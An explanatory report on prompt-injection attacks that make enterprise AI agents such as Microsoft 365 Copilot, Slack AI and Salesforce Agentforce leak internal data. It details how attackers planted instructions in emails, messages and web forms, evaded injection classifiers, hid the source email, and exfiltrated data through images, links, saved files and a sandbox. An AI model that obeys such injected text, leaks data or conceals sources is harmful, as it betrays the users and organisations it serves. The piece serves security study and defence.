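# Zero-click and one-click data exfiltration attacks on enterprise AI agents

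## What are zero-click and one-click data theft from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to data and tools that can take several steps to fulfil a user's request. Companies give such agents access to employees' email, files, chats and customer records so that employees can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers from the company's own data. That access also makes the agent worth attacking. An outsider who cannot log in to a company's systems may still be able to get text to its agent, for instance by sending an email, and an agent that acts on the text can send internal data back to the outsider. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click when the victim does nothing beyond using the agent as usual, and sometimes the victim doesn't need to use it at all. They call it one-click when the victim must take one action that the attacker has prompted, usually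 opening a link. They call the theft itself exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it.

### One harmless request

Suppose an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, to "summarise this week's email on project X". According to Microsoft's description of the product's architecture, Copilot first searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to the organisation's mail, chats and documents, and gets back only items that the employee already has permission to open. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The more general term is retrieval, which means automatically finding emails, files or records and giving them to the model. According to Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot, the search uses an index of vectors, lists of numbers that represent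 features of a text, to find items related in meaning as well as exact matches. An email about the project can therefore turn up even if it doesn't contain the phrase "project X".

Copilot then combines the retrieved emails with the employee's words and may add instructions of its own. This combined text is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer or chooses an action. The model writes its summary from this context, perhaps a dozen messages long, and does not access the mailbox directly. Copilot runs security, privacy and compliance checks on the summary, sometimes going back to Microsoft Graph for more material, and then displays it in a window with formatting and links.

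Other requests need tools, which are functions the agent can call to do things like search a mailbox, query records or fetch a web page. The model writes the tool's name and the inputs it needs, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back into the context for the next step. If the first batch of emails reveals that project X changed its name in March, an agent with a search tool can search again under the old name. Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits*, an undated post from a security company's research group, mentions tools that do more than read, such as those that send email on the user's behalf, update a database or issue calendar invitations. A connector gives an agent access to an account in another service. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how ChatGPT's connectors let it search a company's Google Drive, SharePoint or GitHub.

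An agent can work without a chat window. Microsoft's definition of an agent covers everything from simple question and answer to "fully autonomous task execution", and a company can set an agent to start work whenever an email arrives.

### An outsider's text in the same stream

The permission check in this process stops one employee from reading another's files, but it doesn't block a hostile email sent to an employee, because she is allowed to open her own mail.

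Suppose one of the emails about project X came from outside the company. If retrieval selects it, its text enters the context alongside the employee's request and the internal messages, whether or not anyone has opened it. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. If the outside email contains a passage worded as an instruction, such as to look for passwords and include them in the answer, the model may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. The instructions, as they appear in the context, are called the injected text. They do not always work, because a model can respond differently to the same words on different occasions, but an attacker can send more than one email.

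*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the discovery of the underlying weakness to a company named Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, told to translate a sentence, obeyed an order in the sentence instead. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note calling it "extremely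 difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture.

In these early examples the attacker was the person typing, and the damage was mostly a bot posting nonsense. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the application. It tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot of the time, and on test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker could leave instructions on a web page for a search to find, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in. The paper also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that can read email, access personal data and send messages, as many products companies now use can. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as the application's user going from attacker to victim. It adds that the method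 takes little effort to scale, since one poisoned document can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

### How displaying an answer can send data

To steal data through injected text, an attacker needs an exit channel, a route by which the data leaves. Without one, the injected text might alter a summary, but no data is stolen. An email tool is an obvious exit channel. Displaying the agent's answer can also send data out, and several of the best-known attacks depend on this less obvious route.

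Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that a program turns into headings, bold type, links and pictures. A Markdown link consists of the words the reader sees and the web address behind them. The address can carry data, because whatever follows the site's name is sent to the server as part of the request, and the server's owner can read it in a log. An attacker can therefore inject text that tells the model to write a link to the attacker's server, with a line from a confidential email added to the end of the address. The reader sees only a few harmless-looking words, and a single click on them sends the line to the attacker.

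Markdown images use almost the same notation as links, but a browser loads them without a click. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim started with a link and then reasoned that an image would remove the need for a click. The request, with the stolen data in its address, goes out as soon as the answer appears. The attacker's server doesn't have to return a picture, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of the same flaw, notes that the victim may notice nothing worse than a broken image. Rehberger ranks this among the most common security flaws in language-model applications and lists eleven products in which he found and reported it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat. He also describes a related flaw in workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams,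 which automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview, so a link in a message can leak data before anyone opens it.

The standard protection in a browser is a content security policy, which lists the destinations that software may contact and blocks all others (an allow list). The website sends the policy along with the page, and the browser loads images only from the listed domains. Ravia reproduces the policy that governed images in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It has a few dozen entries, nearly all Microsoft's own domains, and it stopped the simplest version of the image trick. But a rule about images doesn't apply to a link that the user chooses to click, and the browser allows requests to anything that runs on the listed domains. EchoLeak exploited the second of these gaps.

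### Two words borrowed from phones

The terms "one-click" and "zero-click" were first used for attacks on mobile phones. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, explain both in an analysis of spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. In NSO's one-click attacks in 2016, targets received text messages with links, and the attack succeeded only if they followed one. The company later offered zero-click attacks through Apple's iMessage, which needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. The malicious file took effect before the phone displayed the message, so even a careful owner could not avoid the attack. *Exploit archaeology* (2022), a study of NSO's methods, reports six zero-click attacks on iPhones that the company's customers had used since at least 2017.

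When Aim disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the company, called it "the equivalent of the 'zero click' for mobile phones" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Both attacks require little from the victim, but they work differently. The iMessage attack that Beer and Groß analyzed relied on an arithmetic error in image-decoding code, which Apple could find and correct. Injected text relies on the model following instructions, which is what the product is meant to do.

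### What the victim actually does

The comparison is looser than it sounds, even on the victim's side, because reports on AI agents use "zero-click" for two quite different situations.

In one of them, no user is present. The agent starts by itself when something arrives, reads the injected text and acts on it. A post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an agent of this sort that read incoming email and could query customer records in Salesforce. The attacker first learned what tools the agent had, then emailed it instructions for using them. The agent emailed back dozens of full customer records without anyone at the company doing anything. This is as close as an AI agent comes to the iMessage attacks. It also suits attackers, because they can see the result at once and try again with different wording.

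More often, the user makes an ordinary request and the agent retrieves the injected text while answering it. EchoLeak works this way. In Ravia's first-hand account, the email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and retrieval happens to pick it out. Ravia also explains how to make one email relevant to many possible questions, which would be pointless if Copilot acted on every message as it arrived. Goldman's press article instead describes Copilot as scanning the user's email in the background and acting on what it finds, which would make it an attack with no user present. The argument for still calling EchoLeak zero-click is that it requires no particular behaviour from the user. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the victim will "at least occasionally" use Copilot for normal work, and an employee who never does so has little reason to have it.

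One-click attacks start when the user opens a link sent by the attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts Reprompt, a one-click attack on Microsoft Copilot, with EchoLeak because Reprompt did not require the user to type a prompt. EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the user did not have to click anything, but the user did have to ask the assistant a question. Only the one-click attacker has to persuade the user to do something. A suspicious employee may not open a link, but has no reason to be suspicious when asking their own assistant about their own email.

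Specialists disagree about which attacks count as zero-click. Zenity Labs, in its post on 0-click exploits, takes the narrow view that assistants which mostly read and answer, like Copilot, are open "almost exclusively" to one-click attacks, while zero-click attacks affect agents with tools working in the background. But the same passage warns developers not to let an assistant display images, which implies that an assistant can leak data without a click. Zenity Labs has also labeled an attack on ChatGPT's connectors "0click". *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, an August 2026 list from the security vendor Adversa AI, takes the broad view, under which the victim does nothing outside the normal workflow. It includes Remote Copilot Execution, a 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, although Zenity, which named the attack, describes it as leading to "1-click data exfiltration". Whether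 EchoLeak was the first of its kind, as Aim claims, also depends on the definition. Both Zenity and Adversa sell protection for AI agents and may benefit from using "zero-click", the more alarming term.

CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, offers more neutral terms. It classes the user interaction an attack needs as None, Passive or Active, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, reproduces the definitions. An attack on an agent that runs unattended fits None. An attack triggered by an ordinary question to an assistant fits Passive, which covers limited and involuntary contact with the attacker's material. An attack that needs the user to open a link is harder to classify, because Active requires "specific, conscious interactions" and the user is aware of clicking the link but not of what it does.

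In practice, most reports of zero-click theft involve an ordinary user request. Six of the ten entries on Adversa's list concern workplace assistants (the rest concern coding tools, web browsers and a laboratory experiment). Three of the six, including EchoLeak, explicitly begin with a user asking for something routine, such as a summary of the inbox or a look at the budgets. Only one, an attack through a public web form, clearly needs no user, and the list doesn't make the trigger clear for the other two. The sample is small, and a vendor picked it for impact.

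### What counts as a case

To count as a case, an attack needs a named workplace product, a described route from an outsider to internal data, and a public report. The first condition excludes experiments on assistants that researchers built for the purpose, such as Morris II, a self-copying prompt from 2024 that spread between test email programs. The second excludes security notices that give a flaw a number and a severity score without explaining how anyone would reach the data. An attack can count even if no criminal has used it. For example, Aim built a working demonstration of EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which says that no customers were affected.

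## How did an unread email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data?

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that an email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the company's data. In an attack from early 2024, the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click in 2025, and in December 2026 the same research team published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all of these attacks. Because the attacks all hit one product, we can trace what each fix did and did not change.

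### A link with invisible text

Johann Rehberger found the 2024 attack and described it in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The attacker emailed the user, or shared a document, with instructions injected into the text. When the user asked Copilot about the email or document, Copilot followed those instructions and searched the mailbox for other messages. Rehberger had not expected Copilot to run new searches on an outsider's instructions without asking the user, though the injection itself didn't surprise him because nobody had a fix for it. In the demonstrations he sent to Microsoft, Copilot found sales figures and one-time codes for logging in to Slack. The attacker could specify which messages to look for, so the theft could extend well beyond what the user had asked about.

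Rehberger still needed a way to send the data out. Bing Chat had once loaded images from outside servers automatically, but Microsoft fixed that flaw in 2023 after he reported it. He used a link instead. A whole email visible in the link's address might put a user off, so he had Copilot write the stolen text there in Unicode tag characters. Unicode is the standard that gives every written character a number, and its tag characters mirror ordinary English letters and digits but are invisible in most programs. The injected text included a short worked example to help the model with the encoding. The user saw a harmless-looking link and a reminder to click it. One click sent the invisible text to the attacker's server, where the attacker could decode it.

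An attacker could also use this to target one person. Copilot has access to the user's name and job title, as Rehberger notes in his paper, so injected text can tell Copilot to act only if the user is, say, the chief executive.

On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported to Microsoft only that Copilot could write invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that this would matter a good deal as part of a longer attack. On 10 February he sent a complete demonstration that stole sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. The demonstration had stopped working by 2 July, and he disclosed the attack in August with Microsoft's agreement. His paper therefore dates the discovery to February and the fix to July. The January rating is understandable because invisible characters do no harm by themselves, but an attack like this combines small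 weaknesses, and a company that rates each one separately will probably rate them all too low.

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying the invisible characters, stop calling tools automatically and, ideally, stop showing links at all. He asked Microsoft what it had done and got no answer. As far as he could tell from outside, Copilot no longer showed links, but prompt injection still worked.

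### EchoLeak: an email written for a person

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an email without the user clicking anything. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a CVSS score of 9.3. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and could send the email from any address. Ravia, reporting on his own team's work, describes the defences and how the team bypassed each one. The later case study by Reddy and Gujral fills some gaps with its own sample wording, so Ravia is the better source for what Aim did.

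Microsoft used classifiers, which are models trained to sort texts into categories, to catch injected text before it reached Copilot's main model. Microsoft calls them XPIA classifiers, after "cross-prompt injection attack", its name for indirect prompt injection. Aim's researchers got past them with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot.

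This worked because ordinary business email is full of instructions. A manager asking a colleague to look up the latest figures and put them in a reply writes much the same sentence as an attacker trying to steal them. A classifier that blocked every such message would make Copilot useless for email, so it has to separate good purposes from bad ones by wording alone. Ravia calls detecting such an email "inherently difficult" but does not call it impossible. He adds that injected text can cover any subject in any tone or language, and that there are few good collections of real examples for training a classifier.

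To enter the context, the email also had to be picked out of a full mailbox by Copilot's search. Ravia assumes for the sake of explanation that the search uses vectors, where each passage of text is a point in a space of meanings and a question retrieves the passages nearest to it. A short email about one subject occupies one point, so only a question close to that subject will retrieve it. An attacker can match a wider range of questions by sending many emails or, as Aim did, one very long email that the system splits into many passages.

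The researchers first looked for a way to spread the passages out. They changed some of a text's characters at random and measured how far its vector moved, using an embedding model (a program that turns text into vectors) from OpenAI. The similarity between the original and the altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 would mean that the two vectors point the same way. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science were more similar to each other. A language model can still understand text with a few scrambled characters, so in principle an attacker could scatter copies of one instruction all over the vector space. But Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not plan where the copies would land. Instead, it wrote the email as a set of guides to personnel matters, such as joining the company or taking leave, and repeated the instructions under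 each heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia says this raised the retrieval rate but gives no figure, so the chance that any one question would have set off the attack remains unclear.

### From a removed link to a loaded image

With the injected text in Copilot's context, the researchers first considered sending data out as Rehberger had, through a link to their own server. But Copilot now removed external links from its answers before the user could click them, and was supposed to leave only safe ones, such as links to internal pages. This may be the change Rehberger noticed in 2024, though Microsoft has not said so.

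The filter failed because it recognised only one way of writing a Markdown link. In the usual form, the address comes directly after the words that the reader sees. A writer can also put the address further down and connect it to the words with a label, like a footnote. Copilot's filter missed this second form, but the software that displayed the answer supported it, so the link still worked. This was a conventional programming error, because the filter recognised fewer kinds of link than the display software did.

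Aim now had a one-click attack, similar to Rehberger's a year earlier. The click still gave some protection, because an employee who has asked about parental leave has no particular reason to follow an unfamiliar link. The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link. The filter was meant to remove outside images too, but, as with links, it missed those with the address on a separate line.

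### A permitted server that passed the data on

The browser then blocked the request to the researchers' server, which was not on the list of domains allowed by Copilot's content security policy. The researchers could make the browser contact any listed domain, but only to load an image, so it would not run code from that address or follow a redirect to another site. They therefore needed a listed server that would fetch an outside address itself.

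They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, which has a function that collects material from other sites to embed in a page. The attacker could set up a SharePoint site and have that function call the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. This let Aim get the data out, but only if the victim had already accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a similar function in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser asked a Teams server for an image, and that server contacted the attacker's server on the browser's behalf, sending the data with the request.

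Willison, who wrote about EchoLeak the day it was disclosed, calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning it sends visitors on to any other address. In Ravia's account, however, the Teams server made the onward request itself. The difference matters for defence because a browser policy can control which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. Willison's main criticism, that the list was too wide, holds either way.

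Copilot normally names the sources of its answer, and a reference to a strange email could have made the user curious. To prevent this, the researchers wrote in the email that its "recipient" must never mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources.

According to Ravia, the attack could take the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details preloaded into the conversation, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The injected text told the model to pick the most sensitive item, a step that Aim calls an "LLM scope violation" because it gives an outsider's email access to internal material. In the attack Ravia describes, the injected text draws on what is already in the context, so what leaked would have depended on what the employee was asking about, and the attacker could not choose it in advance. The leak could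 be serious, but it was narrower than some press coverage implied. Fortune (2025) wrote that Copilot went "digging into internal files", which sounds more like the attacker-directed search that Rehberger had demonstrated.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Adir Gruss of Aim told Fortune that five months was "on the (very) high side" for such a repair. He also said Microsoft had called the finding groundbreaking. No one is known to have exploited the flaw, but Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

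### Was EchoLeak the first attack of its kind?

The press repeated the broadest version of the claim that EchoLeak was a first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported "a world first", and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) called it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Ravia makes the same broad claim in the summary at the top of his own post. Further down, he calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. In the questions and answers at the end, he claims more cautiously that it is the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product to have an AI weakness at its core, not depend on specific user behaviour and not restrict which data can leak.

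Similar flaws were known before EchoLeak. Microsoft had fixed Bing Chat's image flaw two years earlier, and Rehberger had listed eleven products with flaws of that type six months before Aim disclosed EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak. That is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's list, unless they meant only that no thefts by criminals had been confirmed, which was also true of EchoLeak.

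Copilot had leaked data before. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes a video that Michael Bargury showed at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. In the video, a user asked Copilot to summarise a specific email, and hidden text in that email made Copilot leak data.

Ravia anticipates this comparison, saying that earlier attacks either required the user to refer the chatbot to a malicious source or strongly limited what data could leave. The DEF CON case fits his description, but Rehberger's attack fits it less well. Its demonstration also began with the user asking about a particular document, but Rehberger noted that retrieval could deliver the injected text just as well, which is how EchoLeak's email arrived. His attack still needed a click to send the data out. None of these earlier attacks on Copilot combined an unrequested email, retrieved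 during an unrelated question, with a way to send data out that needed no action from the user. The comparison is therefore consistent with Aim's careful version of the claim but not with the headline version.

Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", and saw no new pattern or need for a new term. He argued that language models cannot take account of where text came from once it is in the context, and that this had been the problem with prompt injection from the beginning.

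He is right about the pattern. Ravia himself says that EchoLeak is best classed as indirect prompt injection. He argues for a narrower category because it would help people build better protection, just as naming one type of memory error helped programmers design a specific guard against it. Aim also sold such protection and recommended it at the end of the post, so the company had a commercial interest in presenting the threat as new. The more lasting contribution of its report is probably the detail on how Microsoft's defences failed. Earlier demonstrations had often hit products that displayed outside images with little to stop them, but Microsoft had already installed the usual protections in Copilot, and Aim got past all of them.

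### ReLeak: three new ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research team became part of Cato AI Labs. The team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, reports three more zero-click ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three begin with an unread email that retrieval brings into the context when the employee asks an ordinary work question. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings, adds that the employee did not have to approve any extra permission.

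One route again used an image. Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search service Bing fetched it from the attacker's server, delivering the data. This is EchoLeak's last step with Bing in place of Teams. Microsoft had some warning that Bing could be used this way. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) had described a one-click attack on Copilot that, Antipov notes, used a similar channel. An older hint was the presence of Bing's domain in the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

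Data could also leak through files. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the injected text made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers process files in the background after they are saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, and this processing followed the link. According to Antipov, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended in Cato's tests, even if the employee never opened the file, so closing the chat on suspicion would not have stopped the leak.

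The most direct route used Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that writes and runs small Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and had the code send confidential data straight to an outside server, without needing an image or link.

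Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September (CVE-2026-78501), the handling of saved files on 11 November (CVE-2026-124132) and the Bing image route on 15 November (CVE-2026-124115). It rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws, and Faisal found that two of the three CVE entries still lacked full records. Microsoft again made the changes on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

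Neither news report mentions a known victim, but it is unclear whether that claim comes from Microsoft or Cato. The introduction to Faisal's article says Microsoft reported that the flaws affected no customers. The body of the article, like Antipov's, says only that Cato knew of none. Cato's statement is weaker because a security company cannot see most customers' systems.

### What Microsoft had repaired by then

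The attacks differ most in which machine finally contacts the attacker's server.

| Attack | What the victim did | What contacted the attacker's server | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text in a link | Asked about the hostile email or document, then clicked | The victim's own browser | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | A Teams server | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, image | Asked an ordinary question | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
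| ReLeak, saved file | Asked an ordinary question | Background processing of files in OneDrive and SharePoint | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Asked an ordinary question | Code running in Copilot's sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

In 2024, the data left from the victim's own machine. In every later case, the final request came from a Microsoft service or from code that Copilot ran. A security team monitoring the office network for connections to unknown servers would have found none in those cases, because the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft.

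Older defences offer limited protection against these attacks. The content security policy constrained EchoLeak by forcing Aim to find a server on the permitted list that it could use. The saved file and the code sandbox bypass the policy because no browser is involved in sending the data. Link removal works on the answer shown in the chat, but the link in the saved file was inside a document. In the Bing case, the browser received a Microsoft address, so a filter that looks for outside destinations may not have removed it.

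Microsoft's fixes for individual exits seem to have held. The 2023 Bing Chat fix forced Rehberger to use a link instead, and links no longer appeared in Copilot's answers by the time he published. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip images and footnote-style links from incoming outside content and offered options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Neither account of ReLeak mentions the Teams route. But Copilot had meanwhile gained new abilities, and each needed its own checks. Faisal lists displaying images, writing files and running code among the abilities that became exits. EchoLeak had already used images, but the earlier attacks had not used the other two.

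Copilot's exposure to injected text had changed much less. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protection against such text failed to block any of the three ReLeak routes. Cato attributed the underlying weakness to Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Rehberger had said in 2024 that prompt injection still worked after the fix, and Aim had shown in 2025 that an email worded for a human reader could pass the classifier. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". It sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from that conclusion, but its results support it as far as the classifier is concerned. The results don't show that the classifier is worthless, because published attacks are the ones that got through, and neither Cato nor Microsoft has said how many attempts the classifier stopped.

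Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse the cases in which Copilot refused, and adjust the next tests accordingly. Finding wording that gets past a classifier used to take patient manual work. If agents can do much of that work, an attacker can make many more attempts, and a defence that blocks most but not all injected text becomes easier to get past.

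## How do forms, documents and tickets carry an attacker's instructions?

Besides email, an outsider's words can enter a company's files through chat messages, sales enquiries, job applications, shared documents and support tickets, and companies connect agents to these records too. Injected text in such a record has no effect until an employee asks a question that brings it into the agent's context, or an automated process makes the agent read it, which may happen minutes or months later. The writer may be an employee, someone the company deals with, or a stranger who filled in a form on its website.

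### A public message that drew out a private key

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, answers questions from a company's messages. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed how one member of a Slack workspace could use the assistant to steal data from another member's private channel. Its *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrates the theft with an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another.

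A developer had saved the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who could not see that channel, created a public one and posted a single message there. In it, the attacker told Slack AI to answer any request for the key with an error notice containing a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address. When the developer later asked Slack AI for the key, retrieval brought both messages into the same context, and Slack AI wrote the notice as instructed. If the developer clicked the link, the key went to the attacker's server.

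Slack AI was answering the developer, who was entitled to read both messages, so no permission check failed. The attacker never read the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it, because the model combined the two messages. PromptArmor's test question also brought up other messages about keys, and PromptArmor took this as a sign that an attacker might get secrets without naming them.

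The victim had little chance of working out where the link came from. The attacker's channel had one member, and other people would see it only if they searched for it. But Slack AI drew on all public channels, including ones the victim had never joined, and its answer cited only the victim's own private message. In a second demonstration, the attacker's message named a colleague, such as the victim's manager, and Slack AI showed a phishing link when the victim asked for a summary of that person's messages. This time it cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were more or less random.

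PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack judged the evidence insufficient and replied that any member can search public channels, which was "intended behavior". Any member could indeed search for the attacker's message, but PromptArmor was complaining about the theft of the private key. Slack seems to have thought the first demonstration video showed someone looking up public information. PromptArmor then published its report, and Slack announced a patch a day later, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The title's phrase "insider phishing" fits the second demonstration better than the theft of the key.

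The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, so only a dishonest colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account could carry out the attack. That limit may have weakened on the day of PromptArmor's report, when Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well as messages. An employee could now download a PDF and upload it to Slack without knowing it contained hidden instructions, and the attacker who wrote them would need no account. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and didn't try this, but thought it "highly likely" to work.

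### ForcedLeak: a stranger's sales enquiry

An attacker doesn't need an account to submit instructions through a web form. Salesforce, whose main product is a database of customer records, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that lets a company put an enquiry form on its website. Whatever a visitor types goes into the database as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Sales staff can then use Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, to help them work through the leads.

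Noma Security found that a visitor could use the form to steal customer data, and named the attack ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma's report at length and describes how the researchers built the attack. They first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce. It answered them, which suggested that it wasn't closely restricted to its job. The researchers then searched the form's fields for a place to put injected text and chose the description box, because it accepted entries long enough for multi-step instructions.

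The researchers also had to work out what an employee might ask. They wrote a routine-sounding sales request about a new lead that made Agentforce read the description box. Agentforce carried out the request and also followed the instructions in the box. It looked up sensitive lead information in the database and produced an image whose address contained that information.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked that image, but Noma found a domain on the policy's list of permitted domains whose registration had lapsed. Its name sounded like one of Salesforce's own, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The browser still allowed requests to the domain, regardless of who owned it. In Noma's view, the theft "would have been impossible" without this gap.

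Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack. Both got past an allow list. The EchoLeak researchers had to find a permitted Microsoft server that would pass data on, whereas an attacker using ForcedLeak could own a permitted server. This was possible because a domain stayed on Salesforce's allow list after its registration expired, and apparently nobody had checked it.

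The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, slightly above EchoLeak's, and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma wrote both the attacker's text and the employee's question, and refined the question until the attack succeeded, so its demonstration doesn't show how many real questions would have triggered the theft. Noma lists "predictable employee queries" among the causes, which is fair, since people who handle sales leads ask much the same things every day.

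About seven weeks before Noma published ForcedLeak, Zenity presented a similar attack, named Prompt Mines, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 (Zenity, 2025). An outsider used a support form or support email address to plant instructions in Salesforce's customer records. The instructions stayed there until a user's question brought them into the context of Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant. Prompt Mines altered or corrupted records, while ForcedLeak used the same kind of entry to take data out.

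### What Salesforce's first repair left open

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and, from 8 September, enforced an allow list called Trusted URLs. Agents could no longer write links to an outside domain or load images from it unless the customer's administrator had approved it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that the change was mandatory, and that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents relied on or risk disruption. A company's protection therefore depends partly on which domains its administrator approves. PromptArmor warns against approving broad address patterns that include sites where anyone can post material, and recommends blocking images from a domain unless the company needs them.

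Salesforce described the new control as protection against data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". A stranger could still put text in a lead, and Agentforce could still treat that text as instructions and look up other records. The fix depended entirely on the check that decides which addresses are safe.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record a second change around the same time. In August 2025, the company began requiring confirmation before Agentforce carried out certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. The advisories don't mention ForcedLeak, and the change would not have stopped it, because ForcedLeak only read records and displayed an image.

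Public forms were reported as an attack route again in April 2026. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the company Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract corporate data from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Both vendors issued patches. The entry, whose summary is labeled as written by AI, also claims that the flaws "were exploited in practice". That phrase could also describe a researcher's demonstration, so it is weak evidence of a real theft.

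### SalesBleed: the same form a year later

On 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after Noma's announcement, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, another attack through Web-to-Lead. The attacker again submitted an enquiry containing instructions and waited for an employee to have Agentforce process it. According to a Japanese news report, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the agent in Zenity's tests had access to Leads and also to Accounts, the records of companies that a business deals with. A stranger's enquiry could therefore extract information about established customers. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity used the injected text to request company names and deal sizes. Zenity said it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which usually includes contacts.

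The data had to get past the Trusted URLs check, which mishandled some domain endings and some special character sequences, so it could let through an address the administrator had never approved (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*). EchoLeak exploited a similar mistake in Copilot's link filter.

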